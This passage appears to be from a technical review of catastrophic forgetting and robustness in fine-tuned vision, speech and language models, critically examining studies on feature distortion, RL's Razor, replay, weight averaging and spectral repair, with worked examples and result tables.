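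The study compared seven ways of fine-tuning a vision transformer. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, linear probing changes only the output layer, and BitFit changes only the bias terms, the constants added at each layer. LoRA adds low-rank updates to the attention layers, Adapter and Compacter insert small new modules, and (IA)³ learns factors that rescale the network's internal signals. The study tested the models under attack on five datasets, with perturbations limited to 1/255, and used a sixth dataset, DomainNet, for out-of-domain tests.

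Early in training, Li and colleagues measured accuracy every 50 steps. On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for most methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. The early rise is expected because the output layer starts from random values, and a model that can't yet classify clean images can't classify attacked ones. They attribute the later fall to the model picking up useful but fragile features, as in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

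They also adapt that theorem to argue that full fine-tuning lets a model rely on weaker features than partial fine-tuning does. The calculation doesn't support this, because it represents full fine-tuning as doubling every weight of a linear classifier. Doubling the weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so it can't make the classifier more or less vulnerable.

### The area under the Pareto frontier

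To compare methods, Li and colleagues plot every measurement from a training run, with robust accuracy on one axis and clean accuracy on the other. They drop any point that another point beats on both accuracies. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, the best trade-offs reached during the run. The score is the area under this frontier.

Suppose a run passes through four points, with clean/robust accuracies of 60%/20%, 80%/25%, 88%/18% and 90%/10%. The second point beats the first on both measures, so the first is excluded. The area under the other three is about 0.22. The final model's robust accuracy is only 10%, but the score also counts the 25% reached earlier in the run. The score therefore measures what a developer could get by stopping at the right moment, and is a poor measure of the final model.

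| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

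Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter suits complex ones. Their results support the first claim well, since BitFit's area was 81.5% above the average on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100 (the paper swaps these two figures). The support for the second claim is weaker, because Compacter's area exceeds BitFit's by only 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets. The paper also reports that Compacter was 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256, but the advantage calculated from the areas is 24% on that dataset and 57.5% on dog breeds.

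### Out-of-domain accuracy in the same experiments

DomainNet contains about 587,000 images in six styles. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned on one style and tested on the others, out-of-domain accuracy rose together with accuracy on the training style and then levelled off somewhat below it. Out-of-domain accuracy declined only slightly late in training, whereas accuracy under attack fell sharply.

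Their explanation is that attacks exploit fragile features, whereas recognising an object in a new style depends on features that carry over. This seems right. An attacker deliberately pushes fragile features towards the wrong class, so a model that relies on them more will make more mistakes. A change from photographs to sketches may make the same features useless, but there is no reason to expect it to push them all towards the wrong class.

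Full fine-tuning had the highest out-of-domain accuracy, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%. In the SGD experiments of Hwang and colleagues, linear probing lowered the accuracy of CLIP models by about 2 points and full fine-tuning by 38. The two studies measure different things. The model in the DomainNet tests began with a random output layer and could not name the objects, so its accuracy could only rise from chance. The 73% and 61% are also the highest values reached during training, which would hide a later decline. CLIP models could already classify the other test sets before fine-tuning, so a loss of that ability could be measured.

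## Measurements during fine-tuning that test whether the loss is forgetting

To test whether forgetting causes the loss of accuracy, researchers measure how far a model moves from its original state during fine-tuning and whether it loses more accuracy the further it moves. Most of these studies used ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on unaltered inputs, so they provide only indirect evidence about the accuracy lost by training on noisy or attacked inputs.

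### Changes in parameters, features and outputs

Parameter distance is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes. Feature similarity compares a layer's outputs before and after fine-tuning. A common version, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 if the outputs for different inputs keep the same arrangement relative to one another and falls towards 0 as the arrangement changes.

KL divergence compares outputs. If the original model gives answer $y$ to input $x$ with probability $\pi_0(y\mid x)$, and the tuned model gives it with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, the divergence is

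$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

It is zero when the outputs are identical, and large when the tuned model gives very low probability to answers that the original favoured.

These measures can disagree even in a network with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The network computes the feature $bx$ from an input $x$, then the score $abx$, and assigns the label "positive" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-abx})$. The original network has $a=10$ and $b=0.1$.

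| Change (invented example) | Parameter distance | CKA | KL divergence at x = 1 | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a becomes 1, b becomes 1 | 9.0 | 1 | 0 | All unchanged |
| b becomes −0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.46 | All reversed |

A large change in the parameters left every output unchanged, while a change about 45 times smaller reversed every prediction. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 in both cases because it ignores changes of scale and reflections. KL divergence detects the reversal, but only on the inputs used to compute it, so it can miss forgetting when a model keeps its answers to one kind of question and loses its answers to another.

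All three measure how much the model has changed, whatever the cause. If robustness requires a model to stop using fragile features, the model also moves away from its original state, so a large distance can result from a trade-off as well as from forgetting.

Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, found that CKA can also miss real changes in large networks. For each test image, they constructed a second image with almost the same features in a given layer of the original model, then checked whether their features still matched after ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. In the early layers, CKA stayed close to 1, but the paired images' features matched less closely. The layers had lost some of their ability to ignore particular changes in an image, the kind of ability robustness depends on.

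Merlin and colleagues also tested the model on corrupted images throughout training. Accuracy on clean images kept rising, while accuracy on the most severely corrupted ones peaked within the first few passes and then fell. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with attacked images.

### Feature distortion

A new, randomly initialized output layer makes large errors at first, which produce large gradients throughout the network. Training therefore changes the features before the output layer has learned to use them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call this damage feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

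They analyse a linear network $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, in which the matrix $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the output layer. For squared error on training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B L=2\sum_i\big(v^\top Bx_i-y_i\big)\,v\,x_i^\top$$

Every term contains a training input $x_i$, so gradient descent changes $B$ only within the span of the training inputs. It doesn't change the features of inputs orthogonal to all the training inputs.

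The effect is easy to calculate for inputs with two numbers and a network with one feature. Let the pretrained feature be $x_1+x_2$ and the correct output $2(x_1+x_2)$, so the ideal output weight is 2. The actual weight starts at 1, and all the fine-tuning examples have $x_2=0$.

| Method | Output weight | Feature after training | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 2 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 |
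| All parameters | 1.41 | 1.41x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Output layer first, then all | 2 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 |

When everything trains at once, the output weight and the feature's weight on $x_1$ rise together until their product is 2. The feature's weight on $x_2$ stays at 1, so the network is right on the fine-tuning data but wrong on $(0,1)$. Stopping early doesn't help, because the output for $(0,1)$ never exceeds 1.41 during training. If the output layer trains first, its weight reaches 2, which leaves no error to distort the feature. In a real network some error remains, but the gradients are much smaller.

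Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks. If the pretrained features are good and the test data include directions missing from the training data, training all parameters leaves an error that stays above zero throughout training. If only the output layer is trained, the error outside the training domain approaches zero as the pretrained features approach perfection. When the features are imperfect, training all parameters fits the training domain better than training only the output layer.

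They then fine-tuned image models on six datasets and tested them on ten out-of-domain test sets.

| Method | Average accuracy in domain (%) | Average accuracy out of domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then all | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training the output layer first gave the best average accuracy both inside and outside the domain, which strongly supports the method. Outside the domain, training only the output layer beat training all the parameters by an average of 6.9 points, but most of that gap came from three test sets. The gaps were 18 to 24 points on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and averaged just over 1 point on the other seven. Training all the parameters was better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble the training data.

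Overfitting late in training doesn't explain the gap. When Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-domain test sets to choose when to stop, training all parameters still reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training only the output layer. The advantage of training only the output layer depended on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained model, training all parameters gave 71% out-of-domain accuracy on a dataset of animal photographs, compared with 66% for the output layer alone.

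On the same dataset, they measured how far the features moved. After training all the parameters, the average distance was 0.0188 for images from the training domain and 0.0167 for others. The features moved less for images outside the training domain, as predicted, but the difference was small, whereas in the linear theory features don't change at all in directions missing from the training data. When they trained the output layer first, the distances fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009. This is better evidence for the theory, because a change designed to protect the features did so, and accuracy outside the training domain also rose.

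Feature distortion may contribute to the losses that Ngnawé and colleagues found in adversarial fine-tuning, since their models also began with random output layers. The CLIP experiments use captions that already work well instead of an output layer, so distortion can't start in the same way there. But the original CLIP misclassifies almost every attacked image, so adversarial fine-tuning still begins with large errors. Those errors could distort CLIP's features too, and a better output layer might not prevent it.

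### The rise and fall of effective robustness

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested whether forgetting explains another change during ordinary fine-tuning. Among standard image classifiers, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on an out-of-domain test set very closely. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

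$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{out}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{in}}$ and $\text{acc}_{\text{out}}$ are the model's accuracies inside and outside the domain, and $\beta$ is the curve fitted to standard models. For example, the curve predicts that a model with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 will score 82.6% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs. If the model scores 85% on CIFAR-10.1 instead, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. Despite its name, the measure involves no noise or attack.

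In pretrained models, effective robustness started near zero, rose during fine-tuning, and then shrank. It disappeared on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Models trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

As effective robustness fell, accuracy outside the domain kept rising, but more slowly than one would expect from the gains inside it. Andreassen and colleagues point out that the peak in effective robustness is partly an artefact of the measure. A model with equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 would have an effective robustness of about 1 point at 10% accuracy, 14 points at 70% and 4 points at 98%. When they divided each model's effective robustness by the value for such a model at the same accuracy, most of the rise disappeared, but the decline remained.

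If the decline in effective robustness came from forgetting ImageNet, replay, which mixes ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, should slow it. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. By the time it reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had dropped from 69% to 39%. They repeated the run with replay, using 1, 10 or 100 ImageNet batches for every CIFAR-10 batch. ImageNet accuracy then stayed at 63%, which prevented 24 of the 30 points of forgetting, but effective robustness declined as before.

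This counts strongly against the simple account that a model loses effective robustness because it forgets its pretraining task. Training only the output layer also caused about the same decline in effective robustness. The features can't change in that case, so neither forgetting in the features nor feature distortion can be the cause. Something in how the output layer fits the new data must be enough to produce the decline.

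This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding that freezing the features helps on out-of-domain data, because their large gains came on test sets very different from the training data. Andreassen and colleagues ran the replay test and the output-layer comparison on CIFAR-10.1, where Kumar and colleagues also found no benefit from frozen features.

Replay preserved accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but those classes may not cover everything useful the model learned in pretraining. When its effective robustness peaked, a large model correctly classified about 10% of the ImageNet pictures that every standard model got wrong. By the end of fine-tuning, its pattern of successes and mistakes was close to that of standard models. The model may have lost an ability that an ordinary test of the pretraining task doesn't measure.

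### RL's Razor and the distance between outputs

Research on language models has led to a different explanation of forgetting, based on how much their outputs change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (September 2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

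To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to run hundreds of times per method. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. It could answer with any digit of the same parity, so "0", "2", "4", "6" and "8" were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

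Two networks can be equally accurate on this task while one has moved much further from the original. The original network learned to give each of the five correct answers a probability of about 20%. If fine-tuning leaves these probabilities unchanged, the KL divergence is zero. If it raises "0" to 96% and lowers the other four to 1% each, the divergence is 2.1, although every answer is still correct.

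Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well different measures predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Parameter change, three versions | 0.34–0.58 |
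| Feature change, two versions | 0.52–0.55 |

The KL divergence, computed only on digits, the new task, predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing almost perfectly. It predicted forgetting less well in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Large parameter changes sometimes caused no forgetting, while small ones sometimes did.

KL divergence and forgetting could be correlated only because longer or faster training increases both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore calculated which correct answers required the smallest KL divergence and used them for ordinary fine-tuning. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning itself. These experiments are good evidence that, on the digit task, the choice among correct answers matters more than the training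 algorithm.

In their theory, reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it raises the probability of correct answers that the model already gives, and nothing in this process favours a more distant solution. They prove that, under conditions neural networks don't generally meet, it converges to the correct solution nearest the original model, measured by KL divergence with the tuned model as the first argument.

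### Retaining by Doing and the model's own answers

A month later, Chen, Razin and colleagues at Princeton (2026) credited the same advantage to training on the model's own current answers. In *Retaining by Doing*, they trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new task was following detailed instructions, answering MMLU questions or combining given numbers to reach a target. For ordinary fine-tuning, they used answers from a larger Llama model and kept only the correct ones. The table gives gains on the new task and average losses on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a gain.

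| Model and new task | Ordinary fine-tuning, gain | Loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning, gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

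The losses from ordinary fine-tuning are very large, though every training answer was correct and no input was noisy.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama to follow instructions. With REINFORCE, an older algorithm, the model learned less but also forgot little. Forgetting depended more on when the training answers were written. A model fine-tuned on correct answers it had written before training began still forgot a lot, but it forgot little or nothing when they collected new answers from it at the start of each pass through the data.

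The result for answers written before training is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of RL's Razor. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the correct distribution closest to the original, so fine-tuning on such answers should do little harm. But training did not bring the models close to that distribution. The smallest Llama model ended with a KL divergence of 39.3 after learning MMLU this way, compared with 4.1 after reinforcement learning. Repeated training on a fixed set of answers had apparently moved it much further than the task required. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task.

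Chen and colleagues also tested KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. Across two models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between the two was 0.52. This somewhat understates how well KL divergence predicts forgetting, because the divergences were far larger on the arithmetic task than on the others, and Shenfeld and colleagues make their prediction for a given new task. But the prediction also fails within single tasks. In four of the six comparisons between fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers and on the larger model's answers, the version with the larger KL divergence forgot less. KL divergence therefore ranks changes of similar size poorly, but it separates large changes from small ones well, since the reinforcement-learning versions always had by far the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

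Both explanations fit most of the evidence, since training a model on its own current answers usually keeps it close to the original. They differ on whether using current answers or staying close to the original protects earlier abilities. The digit experiment supports closeness, because carefully chosen fixed answers worked better than the model's own. Such answers are hard to calculate for language models, so fresh answers from the model may be the best practical substitute. But these don't guarantee protection, since reinforcement learning also caused forgetting in a simulation by Chen and colleagues when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

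Later results are mixed too. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Each comparison used only six results. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), helpfulness and safety scores fell as KL divergence grew, but they fell less in larger models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the attention heads' original functions, and that KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting. *GFT* (2026) uses KL divergence in its analysis as a substitute for measuring forgetting, which seems premature given these exceptions.

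### How correct answers can cause forgetting

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that wording alone can cause forgetting. The proof uses a model in which several answers have the same meaning, as "4" and "four" do, and the output is the answer with the highest score. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches this model the teacher's preferred wording, while reinforcement learning rewards every correct wording equally.

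Suppose the teacher always writes "yes" for a positive answer but divides negative answers equally between "no" and "nope". Fine-tuning then concentrates the positive score in "yes" and splits the negative score between "no" and "nope". As a result, "yes" can score higher than either of them on some inputs whose correct answer is negative.

Liang and colleagues start from a model that makes no errors on an earlier task and has no preferred wording. They prove that ordinary fine-tuning on the next task causes errors on both tasks over a limited period of training, while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof requires a linear model, exact gradients averaged over all inputs, and a teacher whose preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. The proof doesn't show how much of the forgetting in large language models has this cause.

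### Measurements with noisy or adversarial inputs

Dong and colleagues repeated the parameter measurements in adversarial fine-tuning of language models, and Wang and colleagues did the same for CLIP. Both found larger distances, but this is weak evidence that forgetting caused the losses, because parameter distance predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment.

The CLIP studies mainly use features and outputs in training penalties. The gains from adding FARE's feature loss to training with labels are more informative than a distance measured after training. PMG-AFT's output penalty doesn't test Shenfeld and colleagues' best predictor, because the penalty is computed on attacked images and puts the tuned model first in the KL divergence.

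The main experiments on feature distortion, effective robustness and reinforcement learning used unaltered training inputs. Merlin et al. and Li et al. used corrupted or attacked images only to test models during ordinary fine-tuning.

A more direct test would fine-tune copies of one model with and without noise at several learning rates, then plot how much of an earlier ability each copy loses against its KL divergence from the original model on clean inputs. If the noise-tuned copies lost more than the clean-tuned ones at the same divergence, the noise would be causing damage that divergence doesn't explain. If all the copies lay on one curve, noise would probably cause forgetting by increasing the divergence. Even then, a trade-off between robustness and accuracy could be what makes the larger divergence necessary, so the experiment would also need models trained from scratch with the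 same noise.

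## Controlled tests of remedies

Some remedies for lost accuracy preserve a model's existing abilities, and others change how it is trained for robustness. Testing a remedy with ordinary fine-tuning can show that it prevents forgetting, but showing that a model keeps its clean accuracy while becoming robust requires training on noisy or adversarial inputs and measuring both clean and robust accuracy.

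### Replay with original and self-generated text

Replay adds a second term to the training loss. Marek and colleagues used this form for language models:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the fine-tuning text. The second, the replay term, has weight λ and keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour on text like its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues compared two versions of the replay term. One is the next-token prediction loss on the replayed text, as in pretraining, and the other is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and those of the model being fine-tuned.

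The choice matters when the replayed text differs from the original pretraining text. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 70% to "the" and 30% to "a" after some phrase, but each follows half the time in the replayed text. Training on the next token pulls the model towards 50% for each. The KL penalty keeps it at 70% and 30%, because its target is the original model's prediction.

The main trial used a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of general web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Plain fine-tuning, the control, made the model better at predicting mathematical text but worse at predicting web text. The KL penalty prevented most of this decline, and next-token replay did only slightly worse. Text generated by the model itself worked as well as the real pretraining data.

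Self-generated text is useful because developers often keep their pretraining data private. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model trained to answer prompts, still wrote text much like pretraining data when given only the marker that begins a document. Its samples included a research title, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

Marek and colleagues then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting by the model's accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, both with self-generated text and with another model's pretraining data. Next-token replay of the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, probably because it taught the model a new distribution, as in the example above.

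Replay adds computation to each training step. In most of these experiments, the replay batch was a quarter the size of the fine-tuning batch, and the KL penalty also needs predictions from the original model. But replay can shorten training overall, because with it the models could train at a high learning rate and forget little. Without replay, a developer can reduce forgetting by lowering the learning rate, but at low rates, cutting the rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps.

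Replay failed when a model had no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two models with 6 million parameters mainly on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. With replay, the briefly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The model trained for longer could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. They cite an estimate that language models store 2–4 bits per parameter, which would limit a model of this size to about 1.5–3 megabytes. Most of their models had at most 46 million parameters, so it isn't clear how soon larger models reach this limit.

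They did not train on noisy or adversarial inputs. A developer fine-tuning for robustness could apply the KL penalty only to clean inputs and let the model change its answers to noisy ones. The penalties that tie CLIP to its original outputs or features are similar to this method, and they gave mixed results.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Weight averaging needs neither old data nor further training. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original model's parameters and $\theta_1$ for those after fine-tuning, the averaged model has the parameters

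$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

The averaged model is the original model when α = 0 and the fine-tuned one when α = 1. A developer can try several values of α and keep the best. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than either of the others.

Averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. The small network from earlier computes the score $abx$, which equals $x$ both when $a=b=1$ and when $a=b=-1$. Halfway between these settings, both parameters are zero, so the score is zero for every input. The two networks lie in separate regions of low loss. If fine-tuning instead moves the network from $a=b=1$ to $a=1.4$ and $b=1$, the halfway point gives a score of $1.2x$, which is between the original $x$ and the fine-tuned $1.4x$. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model close enough to its starting point that the loss stays low everywhere between the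 two.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced this method as WiSE-FT in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. "Robust" in the title refers to out-of-domain accuracy. They used ordinary fine-tuning to train a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five out-of-domain sets with ImageNet's classes.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five out-of-domain sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
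| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, produced a model more accurate than either, both on ImageNet and on out-of-domain data. On six more out-of-domain sets, averaging raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered in-domain accuracy by at most 0.3 points. These results are from 2021, and later papers use WiSE-FT as a standard comparison.

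Averaging the weights of two models can produce one that is more accurate than either. This is easiest to see when only the output layer changes, because averaging the weights then also averages the models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original CLIP was more confident on out-of-domain images and the fine-tuned model more confident on ImageNet. Suppose the original scores the right class for a sketch 3 points above a wrong class, while the fine-tuned model scores that wrong class 1 point above the right one. The averaged model scores the right class 1 point higher. On an ordinary photograph, the fine-tuned model may be more confident and correct the original's mistake.

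Averaging also makes the learning rate less critical. Two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but their out-of-domain accuracies differed by up to 8 points. By varying α, Wortsman and colleagues matched or beat the results they got by changing the learning rate or other training settings.

These gains may not carry over to robustness fine-tuning, because averaging can't remove a true trade-off. The model of Tsipras and colleagues has two classifiers, one that uses the weak features and one that is robust. Scaling their scores to the same typical size and averaging them equally gives 97.5% clean accuracy but only about 41% under attack, compared with 95% under attack for the robust classifier alone. The theorem limits any classifier with that clean accuracy to 47.5% under attack.

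IBM averages the parameters of its Granite speech recogniser from before and after fine-tuning on distorted recordings. To measure what the averaging contributes, a developer would have to test accuracy on clean and distorted recordings at several values of the weight α.

### Averaging checkpoints of reasoning models

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, averaged an early and a late checkpoint from the same ordinary fine-tuning run, instead of using the pretrained model. They wanted to restore the variety of a model's answers, which helps when it can attempt a problem several times. If a model solves a problem with probability ρ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

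$$1-(1-\rho)^k$$

Suppose an early checkpoint solves each of two problems half the time, while a late one always solves the first and solves the second 10% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the late checkpoint has the higher average success rate, at 55% compared with 50%. With four attempts, the early checkpoint's average rises to 94% and the late one's to only 67%.

Dang and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned small Gemma and Qwen models on mathematics. Accuracy with a single attempt kept rising, but success over many attempts peaked early and then fell. Both improved when they averaged the checkpoint from the end of the first pass through the data with a later one, weighting the two equally. On a harder mathematics test, where they sampled many answers from Gemma and selected one, the averaged model did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint. The averaged model was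 also a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

Most of these tests used the same kind of problem as the fine-tuning data, so they show that averaging can recover variety lost late in fine-tuning, but not that it recovers unrelated abilities from pretraining.

### Averaging speech recognisers

Plantinga, Yoo and Dhir (2023), in *Continual Learning for End-to-End ASR by Averaging Domain Experts*, applied averaging to speech recognition, again after ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned separate copies of a recogniser on company earnings calls, conversations in African American English, and dinner parties, then averaged the three copies. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the three datasets in turn. The results are word error rates in per cent, and the LibriSpeech columns measure forgetting.

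| Model | Earnings calls | Conversations | Dinner parties | LibriSpeech, easier | LibriSpeech, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer, original | 5.5 | 28.6 | 70.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Conformer, trained in turn | 3.6 | 16.4 | 44.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Conformer, averaged | 3.0 | 18.2 | 45.2 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Whisper, original | 4.9 | 18.8 | 48.5 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Whisper, trained in turn | 4.4 | 13.1 | 43.3 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
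| Whisper, averaged | 3.4 | 15.7 | 43.0 | 3.4 | 7.7 |

For the Conformer model, averaging prevented nearly all the forgetting on LibriSpeech and kept most of the gains on the new recordings. It helped Whisper less on LibriSpeech, because the copy trained on the datasets in turn had lost little accuracy there. Both averaged models did worse on the conversations than the copies trained in turn, which were trained on that dataset last.

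When Plantinga and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on all 5,000 hours of earnings calls, the averaged model had an error rate close to 100%, so they used about 10% of the recordings instead. They suspect that the longer training had moved Whisper into a separate low-loss region, as in the example where averaging two good networks gave a score of zero.

This failure matters for robustness fine-tuning, which often takes more steps and moves the parameters further. Developers should therefore test the averaged model before assuming that it combines the strengths of the two models it was made from.

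### Spectral repair

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, describe a more selective way to combine an original and a fine-tuned language model. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the change into simple components:

$$W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{original}}=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component changes the response to one direction in the input, and the singular value $s_i$ gives its strength. Abro and Tahir assume that a few strong components encode the new task and that the many weak ones are mostly random noise from training on small batches. They therefore keep only the components whose strength is above a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength.

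Suppose a change has components of strength 12, 7, 1.3, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The median is 1.1 and the threshold is about 3.1, so the repair keeps the first two in full and removes the rest. Weight averaging with α = 0.5 would halve all seven.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion on seven tasks each, then tested them on nine other benchmarks. After ordinary fine-tuning, 30 of the 126 results fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. The table shows how much of the damage each method repaired or avoided, and how much of the benefit it kept. It includes LoRA as an alternative to full fine-tuning.

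| Method | Damage repaired or avoided (%) | Gains on other benchmarks kept (%) | New-task accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral repair | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| LoRA | 85.8 | 4.7 | 94.9 |

Spectral repair's main advantage over averaging was that it kept more of the gains, but this depended on the model. By Abro and Tahir's measure of balance, spectral repair was better on six of the seven Qwen tasks and tied on the other, but averaging was better on four of the seven Llama tasks and tied on two.

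In the worst case, fine-tuning on medical questions lowered Qwen's accuracy on school math problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. The reported recovery rates imply that spectral repair restored it to about 82% and averaging to about 86%. Both methods use the original weights, so the recovery doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still had the ability.

Spectral repair needs no data or training and took minutes on one graphics processor. Abro and Tahir estimate that it would take hours for a model with a trillion parameters. The main risk is that it removes every weak component, including useful ones. Abro and Tahir tested it only after ordinary fine-tuning. If a model's resistance to noise depends on many small changes, the repair could remove that resistance along with the forgetting.

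### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

A model fine-tuned with LoRA can still forget, even though its original weights stay fixed, because it uses their sum with the low-rank addition. Suppose a layer passes two numbers through unchanged. A rank-one addition can reverse the sign of the first:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

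Low rank limits how many directions the addition affects, not how much it changes each one.

The evidence on LoRA is mixed. In Abro and Tahir's trial, it avoided most of the damage that full fine-tuning caused, but produced almost none of the gains that full fine-tuning brought on other benchmarks. It seems to have protected the model largely by changing less of its behaviour. But Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less of the new mathematical text than full fine-tuning and forgot more web text. They used the same low learning rate for every method. LoRA often needs a higher one, which could explain why it learned less but not why it forgot more.

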